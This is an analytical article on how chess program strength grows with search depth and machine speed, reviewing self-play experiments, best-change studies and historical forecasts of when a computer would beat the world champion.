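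The draw rate depended mainly on how deeply both sides searched. In the calibration match, the two equal copies, both searching eight plies, drew 43 per cent of their games. The eight-ply copy drew 40 per cent of its games against a seven-ply copy and 41 per cent against a nine-ply copy, so giving one side an extra ply hardly changed the draw rate.

Blass (2000), a regular on the forum where Heinz announced his results, suggested that the openings were responsible. Some openings lead to a draw unless one side makes a gross mistake. A five-ply search still makes such mistakes, and a six-ply opponent can punish them. He argued that beyond ten plies neither side makes them, so a deeper search cannot win from these openings however good its moves are. He had seen games between other programs in which both sides left the opening book with no better option than repeating moves.

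If Blass were entirely right, the deeper copy should have kept its advantage in the games that did not end in a draw. Haworth's table makes it possible to check this.

| Depths in plies | Deeper copy's share of decisive games |
|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 81% |
| 7 against 6 | 85% |
| 8 against 7 | 81% |
| 9 against 8 | 81% |
| 10 against 9 | 81% |
| 11 against 10 | 76% |
| 12 against 11 | 75% |

From eight to ten plies, the share did not change, so the Elo gain fell almost entirely because of the extra draws. From ten to eleven plies, the share dropped by about three standard errors, which Blass's explanation doesn't account for. Between the seventh ply and the twelfth, the extra draws and the lower share mattered about equally, and either alone would have cut the gain from 169 points to about 118.

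Anyone predicting match results has to count draws, because a draw scores only half a point whatever the reason for it. But a rising draw rate is weak evidence that deeper searches have stopped finding better moves, since they may find better moves in positions where no move wins.

### The same test on other engines

Heinz wanted the experiment repeated with other programs, in case his result was peculiar to Fritz 6. Chess enthusiasts repeated it years later. In *Diminishing returns in fixed depth testing revisited*, Ajedrecista reported nine matches of 2,500 games each with the engine Quazar. The fourth ply added 237 Elo points, the seventh 225 and the tenth 147. Between the fourth ply and the tenth, draws rose from 18 to 45 per cent, while the deeper-searching copy lost between 8 and 11 per cent of games. The third ply added 353 points and the second only 200, which fits Althoefer's pattern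 better than anything in Heinz's data.

Another forum member, Adam Hair, contributed 57,792 games played by the engine Houdini, in which each version played others up to two plies shallower or deeper. According to Ajedrecista's ratings for these games, the tenth ply added 167 points and the seventeenth added 79. The gain did not fall with every ply, since the eighth added 154 points and the ninth added 203.

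A third participant objected that the decline might be an artifact of the transposition table, because Quazar had 16 megabytes at every depth, which could handicap the deeper copy. The same concern applies to Fritz, which had 32 megabytes. However, a fixed-depth search continues until it reaches that depth, so a crowded table mainly slows the search, and these matches had no time limit. Hair had also given the deeper versions of Houdini larger tables, and their gains still declined. Three engines by different programmers therefore show a falling gain per ply at the greater depths. The forum experiments were not peer-reviewed, but their matches were far longer than those of the 1980s.

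Ajedrecista found that a simple curve fits the ratings well. Above the first few plies, the rating rises in proportion to the natural logarithm of the depth:

rating = c × ln(depth) + constant

The value of c was about 1,300 for both Quazar between five and ten plies and Houdini between ten and seventeen. Fritz's total gain from six plies to twelve corresponds to a c of about 1,050. Under this formula, the gain from the dth ply is roughly c/d, so it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Ajedrecista chose the starting depths after seeing the data, which he admitted was perhaps "a little cheat".

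### Gains per ply and the cost of a ply

Forecasters needed the gain per doubling of speed, and none of these matches measured it. The copies searched to a fixed depth with no time limit. The result tables for the Fritz matches contain no search times or node counts.

If the branching factor is constant, a gain that shrinks with each ply also shrinks with each doubling. Under Ajedrecista's formula, the rating would then grow very slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

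But the factor may change with depth. Suppose Fritz's seventh ply multiplied the search time by 3, which is 1.58 doublings. Its 169 points then come to 107 per doubling. What the twelfth ply's 84 points are worth depends on its cost:

| Factor by which the 12th ply multiplies search time | Doublings | Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 42 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 53 |
| 1.73 | 0.79 | 107 |

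In the last row, the gain per doubling equals the gain at the seventh ply, so the returns on computing power haven't diminished. This requires the branching factor to fall to about its square root within five plies, from 3 to 1.73. That is a large drop, but pruning more of the tree at greater depths would lower the branching factor.

Odd and even plies can also require different amounts of computation, as they do in perfectly ordered alpha-beta, so it is safer to compare the computation required by plies two apart. Haworth gave much the same reason for comparing the gains of plies two apart.

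The number of nodes a program must search to go one ply deeper can vary widely. In *effective branching factor of chess programs*, Blass posted the output of a later engine, Houdini 1.5, as it searched the starting position. The node count for each depth is the number searched when the engine last reported its preferred line at that depth. From one ply to the next, the count grew by a factor of between 1.2 and 4.9. The average factor was 1.8 per ply between depths 8 and 15, and 2.1 between depths 15 and 22.

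In that search, later plies took more doublings of search time than earlier ones. If Hair's Houdini behaved the same way, its gain per doubling fell even faster than its gain per ply. The comparison is loose, though, because Hair used a later version and Blass's figures come from one position. Answering the question for Fritz 6 would require a record of search times at each depth, or a new series of matches in which one copy has twice as much time as the other.

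## Evidence from move changes, errors and other games

Heinz's matches took several PCs months to play. In 1985 Newborn had proposed a way to study the effect of deeper search that takes less computation and requires no games. A program searches a set of test positions and records its chosen move after each ply. An extra ply can add strength only in positions where it changes that move.

The *best-change rate* is the share of positions in which searching one more ply changes the preferred move. Newborn related this rate to playing strength by assuming that a new move found at greater depth is better than the one it replaces. On that assumption, a falling best-change rate suggests diminishing returns per ply.

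### Best-change rates down to 20 plies

Newborn ran Belle to 11 plies on 447 positions from real games. According to Heinz, the results correlated closely with those of Thompson's self-play matches. Each of those matches had only 20 games, which weakens the support this correlation provides.

Few researchers took up the method until 1997, when the Alberta group had Phoenix and The Turk search about 1,000 positions to nine plies. That year Hyatt and Newborn ran Crafty to 14 plies on 347 new positions. The best-change rate hardly fell between 9 and 14 plies, staying at 15 to 17 per cent.

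Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought, to find out whether Crafty was a special case. DarkThought's rate of move changes averaged 16 per cent between 11 and 14 plies, although it dropped to 13.7 per cent at 14 plies. He later extended the search to 16 plies and still found a rate of about 15 per cent. Programs seemed to keep finding new moves at a steady rate as they searched deeper.

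But a few hundred positions are too few to distinguish a steady rate from a slowly falling one. The standard error formula for match scores works for any percentage, so it also gives the uncertainty in a best-change rate. The table assumes a true rate of 16 per cent and treats the test positions as a random sample.

| Experiment | Positions | Greatest depth, plies | 95 per cent margin, percentage points |
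|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, Newborn | 447 | 11 | ±3.4 |
| Phoenix and The Turk, Alberta group | about 1,000 | 9 | ±2.3 |
| Crafty, Hyatt and Newborn | 347 | 14 | ±3.9 |
| DarkThought, Heinz | 343 | 14 | ±3.9 |
| Crafty, Steenhuisen (openings) | 4,500 | 18 | ±1.1 |

If the rate of move changes really fell by a twentieth with each ply, it would drop from 17 per cent at the ninth ply to 13 per cent at the fourteenth. With 350 positions, that drop would be only 1.4 standard errors, so comparing the two rates would usually fail to confirm it. DarkThought's dip to 13.7 per cent could also be due to chance.

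The last row comes from Steenhuisen (2005), who ran Crafty to 20 plies on the earlier test positions and to 18 on a much larger set of opening positions. He found that the chance of a new best move falls exponentially with depth, shrinking by roughly the same proportion with each further ply. The chance fell faster in positions closer to the end of the game. Since Hyatt and Newborn had also used Crafty, the steady rate they saw probably reflects their small sample and shallower searches, not a general property of chess.

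The rate also depends on the program. In the opening positions of the test set, Crafty's best-change rate stayed around 20 per cent up to 14 plies, while DarkThought's fell to nearly 13 per cent. Heinz, in *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions* (1999), suspected that Crafty's evaluation put more weight on developing pieces quickly. Both programs searched the same positions, so the gap reflects their different evaluations rather than how much was left to discover.

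Guid and Bratko (2007) examined such influences using more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and three programs, Crafty, Rybka and Shredder. Diminishing returns depended on how good the position was for one side and on the quality of the program's evaluation function, and to some extent on the phase of the game and the material left on the board. A best-change curve therefore describes one program on one set of positions. Joining Belle's curve to Crafty's would mix the effect of depth with differences in evaluation and test positions, much as the Szabos' combined curve mixed two programs.

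### Why a changed move need not be a better one

When two moves are almost equally good, a program may choose one after searching an odd number of plies and the other after an even number, switching back and forth as it searches deeper. Each switch raises the best-change rate but hardly affects the quality of play.

Heinz's *Experimental Results* (1999) kept a fuller record of DarkThought's searches to separate such switches from real discoveries. He counted a best change whenever the best move at one depth differed from the best move one ply earlier, and called the new move "fresh" if it had not been the best move at any earlier depth. He also counted returns to the move preferred two or three plies before, which typically happen when several good moves have nearly equal scores. He removed duplicate positions, which left 343 of the 347 that Hyatt and Newborn had used. Even on the original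 347, his count of Crafty's best changes differed from theirs, although he used their result file.

At every depth, between 30 and 50 per cent of the new best moves were fresh. Since the best move changed in 16 per cent of positions overall, an extra ply produced a fresh move in about 5 to 8 per cent of positions. Heinz took the steady supply of fresh moves as support for Newborn's view. But a fresh move can be worse than the old one, and a return to an earlier choice can be valuable if it keeps the program out of a trap.

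Fritz's matches give a reason to doubt that the rating gain from an extra ply is proportional to the best-change rate. Between the ninth ply and the twelfth, Fritz's gain fell from 134 to 84 Elo points, more than a third. Over the same depths Crafty's best-change rate stayed between 15 and 17 per cent, so a proportional gain would have fallen by no more than about an eighth. The comparison involves different programs, but it suggests that best changes at greater depths added less to playing strength, perhaps because more of them came in positions that were drawn whatever the program played.

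The missing quantity is the size of the improvement:

average improvement per move = best-change rate × average improvement when the move changes

Newborn's method measures only the first factor. The second can be large, small or even negative. In graphs from the Alberta work, Junghanns (1997) partly measured it by separately counting the changes that came with a shift in value of at least 10, 25, 50 or 100, where a pawn is normally 100. This removes most of the switching between near-equal moves, but the values still come from the program itself, which may be wrong. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) describes a sacrifice that looks poor until quite far into the search and then becomes the best move. A program that stopped too early would record this good move as a bad one.

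In some mathematical models of game trees, deeper search leads to worse decisions because minimax passes evaluation errors up the tree. Chess programs evidently do better with depth, and researchers had credited minimax's success to the similar evaluations of neighbouring positions and to the many chances to blunder. *Search Versus Knowledge*, by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, tested minimax on the endgame of king and rook against king and found that neither explanation was enough.

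### Judging moves with a noisy oracle

That endgame is convenient because a computer can work out the true value of every position in it and so serve as an *oracle*, a judge that is always right. With an oracle, a researcher could count how often a program's move throws away a win or a draw at each depth, instead of relying on best changes. No oracle exists for full chess positions, so researchers have to use a judge that is usually right, such as a much stronger program or a much deeper search.

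Junghanns and Schaeffer studied the tradeoff between search and knowledge in chess, Othello and checkers. A program with perfect knowledge of a game would not need to search, and a program that could search every line to the end would not need knowledge. Real programs have some of each. Junghanns and Schaeffer used a new metric, which they called the "noisy oracle", to support a revised graph of this tradeoff in all three games.

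A simple case illustrates the effect of the noise. Suppose each position offers one right move and one wrong one. A program picks the wrong move 20 per cent of the time, and the judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the program. They disagree in 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26 per cent of positions. If another ply halves the program's error rate to 10 per cent, they disagree in 18 per cent. The measured improvement is therefore 8 percentage points, while the true improvement is 10. The noise shrinks every improvement by the same fifth, so a curve that flattens would still flatten.

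The weak point of this method is that the judge may not be independent of the program being tested. If the judge is a deeper search by the same program, both use the same evaluation function and tend to make the same mistakes, which the count then misses. They also choose the same move more often as the program's depth approaches the judge's, and at equal depth they would always choose the same move, however bad it was. A curve measured this way therefore flattens towards the end whether or not the gains in playing strength are shrinking.

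Judging moves with a stronger, unrelated engine avoids most of this. *Game Intelligence* (Seven, 2023) scores players on their moves, the result of the game and their strength, using a chess engine as the reference oracle. Researchers in 1997 had no program strong enough to judge the ones they were testing.

### The argument that errors hide diminishing returns

Junghanns and colleagues argued that returns in chess were already diminishing, but that programs made so many errors at depths up to nine plies that the match scores didn't show it. They thought the unusual length of self-play games added to the effect. Junghanns's graphs plot average game length on a scale from 80 to 110 moves. They also track the deeper-searching copy's score after 10 moves, 15 moves and so on, up to the final result.

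A simplified model, which is not theirs, illustrates the argument. In it, a serious mistake always loses, a game without one is drawn, and each extra ply cuts the chance of a serious mistake to a quarter. The table gives the score of the copy that searches deeper when each side has 80, 40 or 10 moves on which it could make a serious mistake.

| Chance of a serious mistake per move, shallower and deeper copy | Score with 80 moves | Score with 40 moves | Score with 10 moves |
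|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 2% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 2% and 0.5% | 76% | 69% | 57% |
| 0.5% and 0.125% | 62% | 57% | 52% |

In the first row the extra ply prevents six serious mistakes per hundred moves. In the second it prevents 1.5, and in the third fewer than 0.4. Despite this decline, the score in the longest games falls only from 80 to 76 per cent between the first row and the second, because one side or the other nearly always blunders in a game that long, and the shallower copy is four times as likely to do so. The score begins to fall steeply only once many games pass without a serious mistake. Matches of 80 games, the longest the Alberta group had, would also have been too short to detect a drop of four percentage points.

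Fritz's results fit this account from eight plies to ten, where the deeper copy won a steady share of decisive games while draws became more common. Beyond ten plies that share fell, so the extra ply must also have become less effective at preventing mistakes relative to the shallower search.

The dispute is partly about how to measure returns. In the model, returns measured in mistakes avoided diminish from the start, while returns measured in Elo points hold nearly steady and then drop. A forecaster needs Elo points, because they predict results, and could reasonably use a straight line where programs still blunder often. The Alberta argument applies when the forecaster extends that line to machines that rarely blunder.

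Heinz welcomed the group's attempt but doubted that its claims would survive rigorous methodological and statistical testing. In later matches with Fritz 6, he found the decline in gain per ply that the group had predicted for chess. But he didn't establish that errors had hidden this decline at shallower depths, because earlier programs, with their different evaluations and search techniques, may have gained more from each ply.

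*The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* (DeCoste, 1997) cited the Alberta work as evidence of significant diminishing returns at around ten plies. DeCoste therefore had "considerable doubts" that Deep Blue's brute-force style would be enough to beat Kasparov. He wrote this before their May 1997 match, which Deep Blue won. Diminishing returns still leave some gain from each extra ply, and neither the best-change data nor the error argument gave a depth at which gains would stop. DeCoste also noted that Deep Blue's designers had worked more on its chess knowledge than on its search before the rematch, so its victory isn't a clean test of search alone.

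### Checkers and Othello

Some of the evidence for hidden diminishing returns in chess came from other games, where they were visible. Schaeffer's checkers program Chinook lost a best-of-40 match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in August 1992, winning two games to his four. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded that additional search stops being worthwhile beyond some point, and that checkers was close to it. They described their evidence as anecdotal. They also expected the problem to be an obstacle to computers dominating chess.

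The Alberta group then used self-play, matching versions of Chinook two plies apart, from seven plies against five up to 21 against 19. In Othello, Mark Brockington's program Keyano played versions of itself one and two plies apart, at depths of up to 11 plies. The group recorded discs as well as wins. The margin in discs can still separate two programs when one wins almost every game. Junghanns and colleagues reported that extra plies brought decreasing benefits in both games. Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan had earlier run self-play experiments with another Othello program, Bill.

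Game length may explain some of the contrast with chess. An Othello game lasts about 30 moves a side, since each move fills one of the 60 squares that start empty. Games that chess programs played against themselves lasted 80 moves or more. In the model above, a program that improves at the same rate shows diminishing returns sooner in the shorter game.

In his reanalysis, Heinz had found the evidence for a decline no more conclusive in checkers and Othello than in chess. Martin Fierz, who wrote his own checkers program, reached a similar conclusion about Chinook. In *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994* (2003), he recalled that the matches had 40 games each, which gave error margins of 5 or 6 percentage points. That is about one standard error for a side that scores 60 per cent and draws half its games. The score would have to fall by about 14 to 17 points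 between two such matches to establish a decline with 95 per cent confidence.

Fierz then repeated the experiment with his own program in much longer matches and got the same result as the Chinook team, this time with statistical significance. He gave no scores, so others can't check how steep the decline was. But his test suggests that the original conclusion was right, even though the original matches couldn't support it.

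Fierz doubted the usual explanation, however. Checkers players must capture whenever possible, so pieces leave the board quickly. Programs also use an endgame database to look up the true value of any position with few enough pieces. By 1994, Chinook's database covered all positions with up to eight pieces, and a search from the starting position could already reach it. Once the lookups show which moves lose, the program avoids them. Fierz guessed that it could therefore go wrong only in the first 10 to 20 moves.

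In checkers, deeper search makes a mistake less likely on each move and also reaches the database earlier, leaving fewer moves on which to make one. In Fierz's example, a player has ten moves on which it could make a mistake when a 15-ply program meets a 13-ply one, but only eight when a 19-ply program meets a 17-ply one. The extra search may improve each move as much as before, but the shallower program has fewer chances to make a mistake. He estimated that chess has about 100 such moves, so if ten extra plies removed ten of them, 90 would remain.

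Heinz had already published Fritz 6 results showing a decline in chess when Fierz concluded that, if he was right about checkers, chess would not show one. The databases may still explain much of the flattening in checkers, but chess programs can have few losing mistakes left to eliminate even without them. Fritz used no endgame databases, and by twelve plies more than half of its games were drawn.

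## Ratings against machine speed and forecasts of a computer champion

Forecasting when a computer would become world champion requires knowing how much stronger a faster copy of a program is than a slower one, and how far the best machine is below the champion. Self-play matches can measure only the first. From the late 1970s, researchers plotted programs' tournament ratings against machine speed or the year. Software, opponents and budgets changed along with the machines, so these plots did not isolate the effect of speed.

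### Ratings against speed

Heinz credits James Gillogly and Newborn with independently publishing the first such attempts in 1978. Gillogly, at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the technology curve that the Szabos later used. Its horizontal axis, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, is the binary logarithm of nodes per second, so the slope is the rating gain per doubling of speed.

Gillogly's program Tech, written in 1970, suited this purpose. It searched every legal move, counted only material in the final positions, and used a little positional knowledge to choose between materially equal moves. Chessprogramming wiki's *Tech* quotes his proposal to use such a simple program as a "technological benchmark" that would improve as computers did. If only the machine changes, any improvement must come from the machine, much as in self-play.

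But the code did change when Alan Baisley, a student at MIT, rewrote Tech in assembly language and made it about 25 per cent faster on the same machine. That is about a third of a doubling, or 32 points under Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling. In 1984 Alexander Szabo wrote Tech 3, which kept the crude evaluation but added a transposition table and other improvements to the search. Because the table lets the program search fewer nodes, Tech 3 could outplay Tech at the same number of nodes per second, so a curve through both would mix the effects of better search and faster search.

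Newborn compared different programs by plotting each one's strength, estimated from its tournament results, against the number of nodes it searched in three minutes (the average time for a tournament move). Teams with faster machines often also had more experience, so gains from experience look like gains from speed in such a plot.

The Soviet program Kaissa and the American program Chess 4.0 drew an exhibition game in 1974. By 1977 both teams had moved to faster computers, and the newer Chess 4.6 beat Kaissa. Marsland takes the win as a sign that the American program had undergone far more development and testing in the meantime.

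A faster machine can also lead programmers to change their algorithm. Cray Blitz, the world computer champion of 1983, originally discarded some moves in every position after a quick evaluation, which saved time but was risky. When a faster Cray computer became available, its programmers could stop discarding moves and keep much of the program's slow-to-compute chess knowledge. Cray Blitz gained from the faster machine and the changed algorithm together, so its tournament results can't show how much each contributed.

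Tournament results are also noisy. In the world computer championships that Regan lists for the 1980s, each program played only five games. An even score over five games has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, or roughly 170 Elo points in either direction. Accounting for draws would reduce this error, but a point on Newborn's plot could still easily be a whole class too high or too low.

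### Ratings by year

David Levy, an international master who wrote widely on computer chess, later worked with Newborn on a plot of chess programs' best tournament performances against the year rather than machine speed. Choosing the best performances favours lucky results. Hardware got faster, software improved and budgets grew over the same years, so the plot gives no estimate of the gain per doubling of speed.

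Combining the effects of speed, software and budgets is an advantage when the only aim is to predict the date of a computer champion. Software may also keep improving and budgets may keep growing, and a forecast based on speed alone leaves them out.

Edward Fredkin, a professor at MIT, funded a series of computer chess prizes, and two of them show how such an extrapolation works. Belle won one in 1983 for reaching 2200, the minimum rating for a US master. Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, won the other in August 1989 for reaching 2500. That is a rise of 300 points in six years, or 50 points a year. At that pace, a machine would reach 2800, roughly the world champion's level, in 1995.

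The projected date for a 2800 rating depends on which milestones are used. Regan gives Deep Thought's rating as 2552, and a line from Belle through that point reaches 2800 in 1993. He also says Hitech passed 2400 in 1988, and using that point instead gives 1998. Both dates are close to 1997, but each line is drawn through only two points, and the calculation treats US and FIDE ratings as equivalent.

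The robotics researcher Hans Moravec drew a longer curve in *ROBOT* (1998). In the chart's caption, he attributes the rise of chess machines to good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions and "especially a ten-millionfold increase" in the number of move sequences they could explore. He places a 1957 program at a rating of about 800 and, in a related chart that Regan describes, Deep Blue at 2700 to 2750. A factor of ten million is 23.3 doublings, so the rise of 1,900 to 1,950 points comes to about 83 points per doubling.

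That figure includes forty years of software improvements, so the gain from speed alone should be smaller. Yet the figure is no larger than most of the self-play estimates, which exclude software improvements. This supports the suspicion that self-play exaggerates the gain against human opponents, but only weakly, because the starting point is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that its researchers could not find the sources of Moravec's ratings.

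### The same program on two machines

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays chess programs against one another and publishes their ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes the list as based on thousands of games at tournament time controls on standard hardware. Each entry in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-02* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) gives the program, the machine, the rating, the margin of error and the number of games.

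When the association tests the same program on an old machine and then on a newer one, the two ratings differ mainly because of the hardware. Dividing the difference by the number of doublings in speed gives the Elo gained per doubling. This estimate is better evidence than Newborn's plot because the program stays the same. It also avoids the main weakness of self-play, since the opponents are other programs.

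In November 2003, Nerici calculated from the Swedish list that doubling speed added about 35 Elo points, less than the 50 or 80 people usually assumed. In *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed* (Nerici, 2003), posted on the Computer Chess Club online forum, he explained why the figure might be lower than Thompson's. Thompson had used self-play, while on the Swedish list an engine on a faster machine plays a range of engines on slower ones, and the results may respond less to speed. Nerici guessed that the gain against human players would be lower still, since engines resemble each other more than they resemble people.

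Another forum member used the same list to estimate the gain for one program, Chess Tiger, and got about 70 points. Programs may differ in how much they gain, but measuring speed is also a problem. His example was a move from a 450 MHz K6 processor to a 1,200 MHz Athlon. That is a 2.7-fold increase in clock speed, or 1.4 doublings, but the two chips do different amounts of work in each cycle. If the newer machine raises a program's rating by 100 points, the gain is 71 points per doubling going by clock speed, but only 50 if the program really runs four times as fast.

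A program's rating can shift for reasons unrelated to speed, because the amount of memory may change along with the processor and the association's testers play different opponents over the years. Small errors also matter because a change of machine covers so few doublings. Over 1.4 doublings, an error of 20 points in the rating difference changes the slope by about 14 points per doubling.

On the same forum, Ricardo Gibert had seen estimates of the gain per doubling between 40 and 100 points, with higher figures in earlier years. He used a simple formula for partial speedups:

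Elo gain = gain per doubling × log₂(speedup)

At 50 points per doubling, a program that becomes 20 per cent faster gains about 13 points. Byrne (2003), in *How many ELO-points can i expect for getting an Engine 20% faster*, agreed that 40 or 50 points was typical by then and suggested that doubling might be worth more on slow machines rated around 2000 and less on very fast ones. Diminishing returns would explain the falling estimates, but part of the fall may be due to a change of method, because the older figures came largely from self-play and some of the newer ones from rating lists.

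### From a slope to a date

To turn a slope into a forecast, divide the rating gap by the gain per doubling to get the number of doublings required, then multiply by the time that each doubling takes:

years = (rating gap / gain per doubling) × doubling time of speed

If the best machine is 250 points below the champion and chess machines double in speed every 18 months, a gain of 100 points per doubling would close the gap in 2.5 doublings, or 3.75 years. At 50 points per doubling, it would take five doublings, or 7.5 years. The next table extends the calculation to a gap of 600 points, roughly the difference between Belle's master rating in 1983 and a champion's rating of 2800.

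| Gain per doubling | Years to close 250 points | Years to close 600 points | Date if the 600-point gap starts in 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.75 | 9 | 1992 |
| 70 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 1996 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 18 | 2001 |
| 35 | 10.7 | 25.7 | 2009 |

Every one of these slopes comes from somebody's estimate, and the dates they produce differ by 17 years.

The row for 70 points comes close to the actual date, but that doesn't show that a doubling was worth 70 points. The formula uses only the ratio of the gain per doubling to the doubling time. A machine that gains 100 points per doubling and doubles its speed every 18 months improves by about 67 points a year. So does one that gains 50 points per doubling and doubles every nine months, and the formula gives the same date for both. Chess machines did not have to follow the pace of ordinary computers, because their builders could design special chips,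 add processors or find a richer sponsor. A forecaster who underestimated how quickly chess machines would double in speed and overestimated the gain per doubling could arrive at the right year by luck.

The rating gap is less of a problem, because Regan later rated the programs by the quality of their moves and concluded that early estimates of their strength were basically right. But the champion's rating can change too. Bobby Fischer's rating peaked at 2785 and Kasparov's at 2851. The extra 66 points would make the forecast date a year later at 100 points per doubling, and two years later at 50.

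Diminishing returns matter far more for a distant forecast than for a near one. If the next doubling adds 100 points, the one after that 90, then 80, and so on down to zero, the machine closes a 250-point gap in 4.1 years, only four months later than it would at a constant 100 points per doubling. It never closes a 600-point gap, because the gains total only 550. A forecaster in 1983 therefore needed to know whether the gains would shrink, but by the mid-1990s this hardly mattered.

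### Forecasts without a measured slope

The most famous forecast came before any of these curves. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A 1997 mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, dates the prediction to 1958 and notes that it took 39 years to come true. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* dates it to 1957 and reports Simon's remark that he was wrong by a factor of four. In that account, however, he predicted only that a computer would beat a grandmaster. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game in 1988, which would make the wait about three times as long as Simon expected.

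In 1968 Levy bet John McCarthy and another AI researcher that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 points to 1.5 (Regan, 2017, *Chess and Informatics*). The program's single win was the first by a computer against a master.

Levy won the bet, but his longer-term forecasts were inaccurate. Around 1973 he speculated that no program would become an international master before the end of the century, and he dismissed the idea of an electronic world champion as science fiction. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes these remarks beside a 1979 interview in which he had changed his mind. Deep Thought passed the rating required for the international master title in 1988 and beat Levy 4–0 in 1989. According to *ComputerChess History*, Deep Thought's operator, Peter Jansen,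 relayed the moves while the machine was thousands of kilometres away in Pittsburgh.

By 1984 the first Belle results were available, but specialists still disagreed about when a computer would become the undisputed expert at chess. Marsland reports that a panel discussed the question at that year's conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. Newborn said five years. Tony Scherzer, who worked on the chess machine Bebe, and Hyatt expected it around the end of the century. Thompson said only that it was inevitable, and Marsland said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

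Marsland doesn't report how the panellists reached their answers, but Newborn's forecast of five years would be hard to derive from his own rule. At 100 points per doubling, closing a 600-point gap takes six doublings, so chess machines would have had to double in speed every ten months.

Marsland had become less sceptical by 1991, when he joined a panel at an international AI conference. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) printed the panellists' statements. Citing faster, cheaper computers with more memory, Marsland thought it reasonable to expect the champion to lose an informal game to a computer within ten years and a 12-game match within 25. He gave no rating gap and no gain per doubling of search speed.

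On the same panel, Schaeffer expected conventional methods to remain inadequate against the champion "for a long time to come". He argued that it was easy to set up positions a computer did not understand at all, and that a thousandfold increase in speed would not help. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, or 1,000 Elo points under Newborn's rule. But Schaeffer's argument concerned particular positions, and a program that badly misjudges some of those can still win matches if its opponents can't often steer the game into them.

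| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted wait for a computer champion, years | Wait until Deep Blue's victory, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | 10 | 39 |
| Newborn | 1984 | 5 | 13 |
| Scherzer and Hyatt | 1984 | about 16 | 13 |
| Marsland | 1991 | up to 25 | 6 |

Deep Blue's victory falls well inside Marsland's limit, although the match was six games rather than twelve. Scherzer and Hyatt came closest. There are only four dated forecasts, and the reasoning behind two of them is not recorded, so we can't tell whether better evidence about speed would have produced more accurate dates.

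### Forecasts from depth and speed

In his 2005 interview, Thompson recalled estimating in the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class. He thought it would compete for the title but might not win. He described the calculations as "really fake-y", and he was speaking eight years after Deep Blue's victory, so he may have remembered the forecast as more accurate than it was.

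Thompson's estimate implies a smaller gain per ply than a straight line through Belle's self-play results. He put Belle at around 2300 when it searched eight plies, 500 points below a champion at 2800. At the straight line's 250 points per ply, a machine would need only two more plies to close that gap. His estimate of 12 or 13 plies works out to 100 to 125 points per ply, or 41 to 51 per doubling of speed at a branching factor of 5.5. Thompson remembered a curve that levelled off, and his estimate seems to allow for that.

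The two estimates give dates roughly a decade apart. Two more plies require 4.9 doublings of speed, which take 7.4 years at 18 months each, so counting from 1983 the machine would catch the champion in about 1990. Four or five more plies require 9.8 to 12.3 doublings, which moves the date to between 1998 and 2001. Thompson gave no date, but a forecaster who used his depth and this doubling time would have come within a few years of the result.

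In a 1990 article for *Scientific American*, Deep Thought's designers Feng-hsiung Hsu, Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk made a bolder forecast that a machine searching a billion positions per second would reach a basic depth of 14 or 15 plies and a rating of 3400. Regan, who reports the forecast, notes that the machine's search extensions would have followed some lines beyond 30 plies.

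A chart Moravec published in 1998 places Deep Thought II, the machine's successor, near 2700 at 11 plies. Reaching the projected 3400 at 14 or 15 plies would require a gain of 175 to 233 points per ply, or 71 to 95 per doubling at a branching factor of 5.5. The forecast therefore assumed that gains about as large as those Belle and Hitech had shown in self-play would also occur at greater depths and on the human rating scale. Regan remarks that Moravec's points up to Deep Thought II lie nearly on a straight line, which seemed to justify the extrapolation.

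Berliner's team reached the opposite conclusion in the same year from Hitech's matches with Lotech. They warned that earlier projections had repeatedly overestimated the gain from search. They argued that small increases in search depth could not make up for a large enough gap in chess knowledge between two programs. They therefore expected that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce world championship chess in the foreseeable future. Campbell co-wrote both this paper and the *Scientific American* article, so the disagreement was not simply between two rival teams.

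The two forecasts concern different machines. Hsu and his colleagues predicted what would happen at a certain speed, while Berliner's team predicted what programmers could not achieve by increasing speed alone. A machine that gained both speed and knowledge could win the title without proving either forecast right or wrong.

### Deep Thought and Deep Blue against Kasparov

Kasparov beat Deep Thought 2–0 in 1989. Its designers continued their work at IBM and built Deep Blue, which Kasparov played in two six-game matches. He won the first 4–2 in February 1996 and lost the second 2.5–3.5 in May 1997.

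The rating formula puts Deep Blue 120 points below Kasparov in 1996 and 58 points above him in 1997. Over both matches, Deep Blue scored 5.5 out of 12, which puts it 29 rating points below him. The comparison with Deep Thought II assumes that Kasparov's true strength was 2800. Moravec's chart gives Deep Blue's depth as 13 plies, two more than Deep Thought II's, and at a branching factor of 5.5, searching two plies deeper takes 4.9 doublings of speed.

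| Evidence for Deep Blue's strength | Rating | Implied gain per doubling since Deep Thought II |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 match | 2680 | −4 |
| Moravec's chart | 2700 to 2750 | 0 to 10 |
| Both matches together | 2771 | 14 |
| 1997 match | 2858 | 32 |

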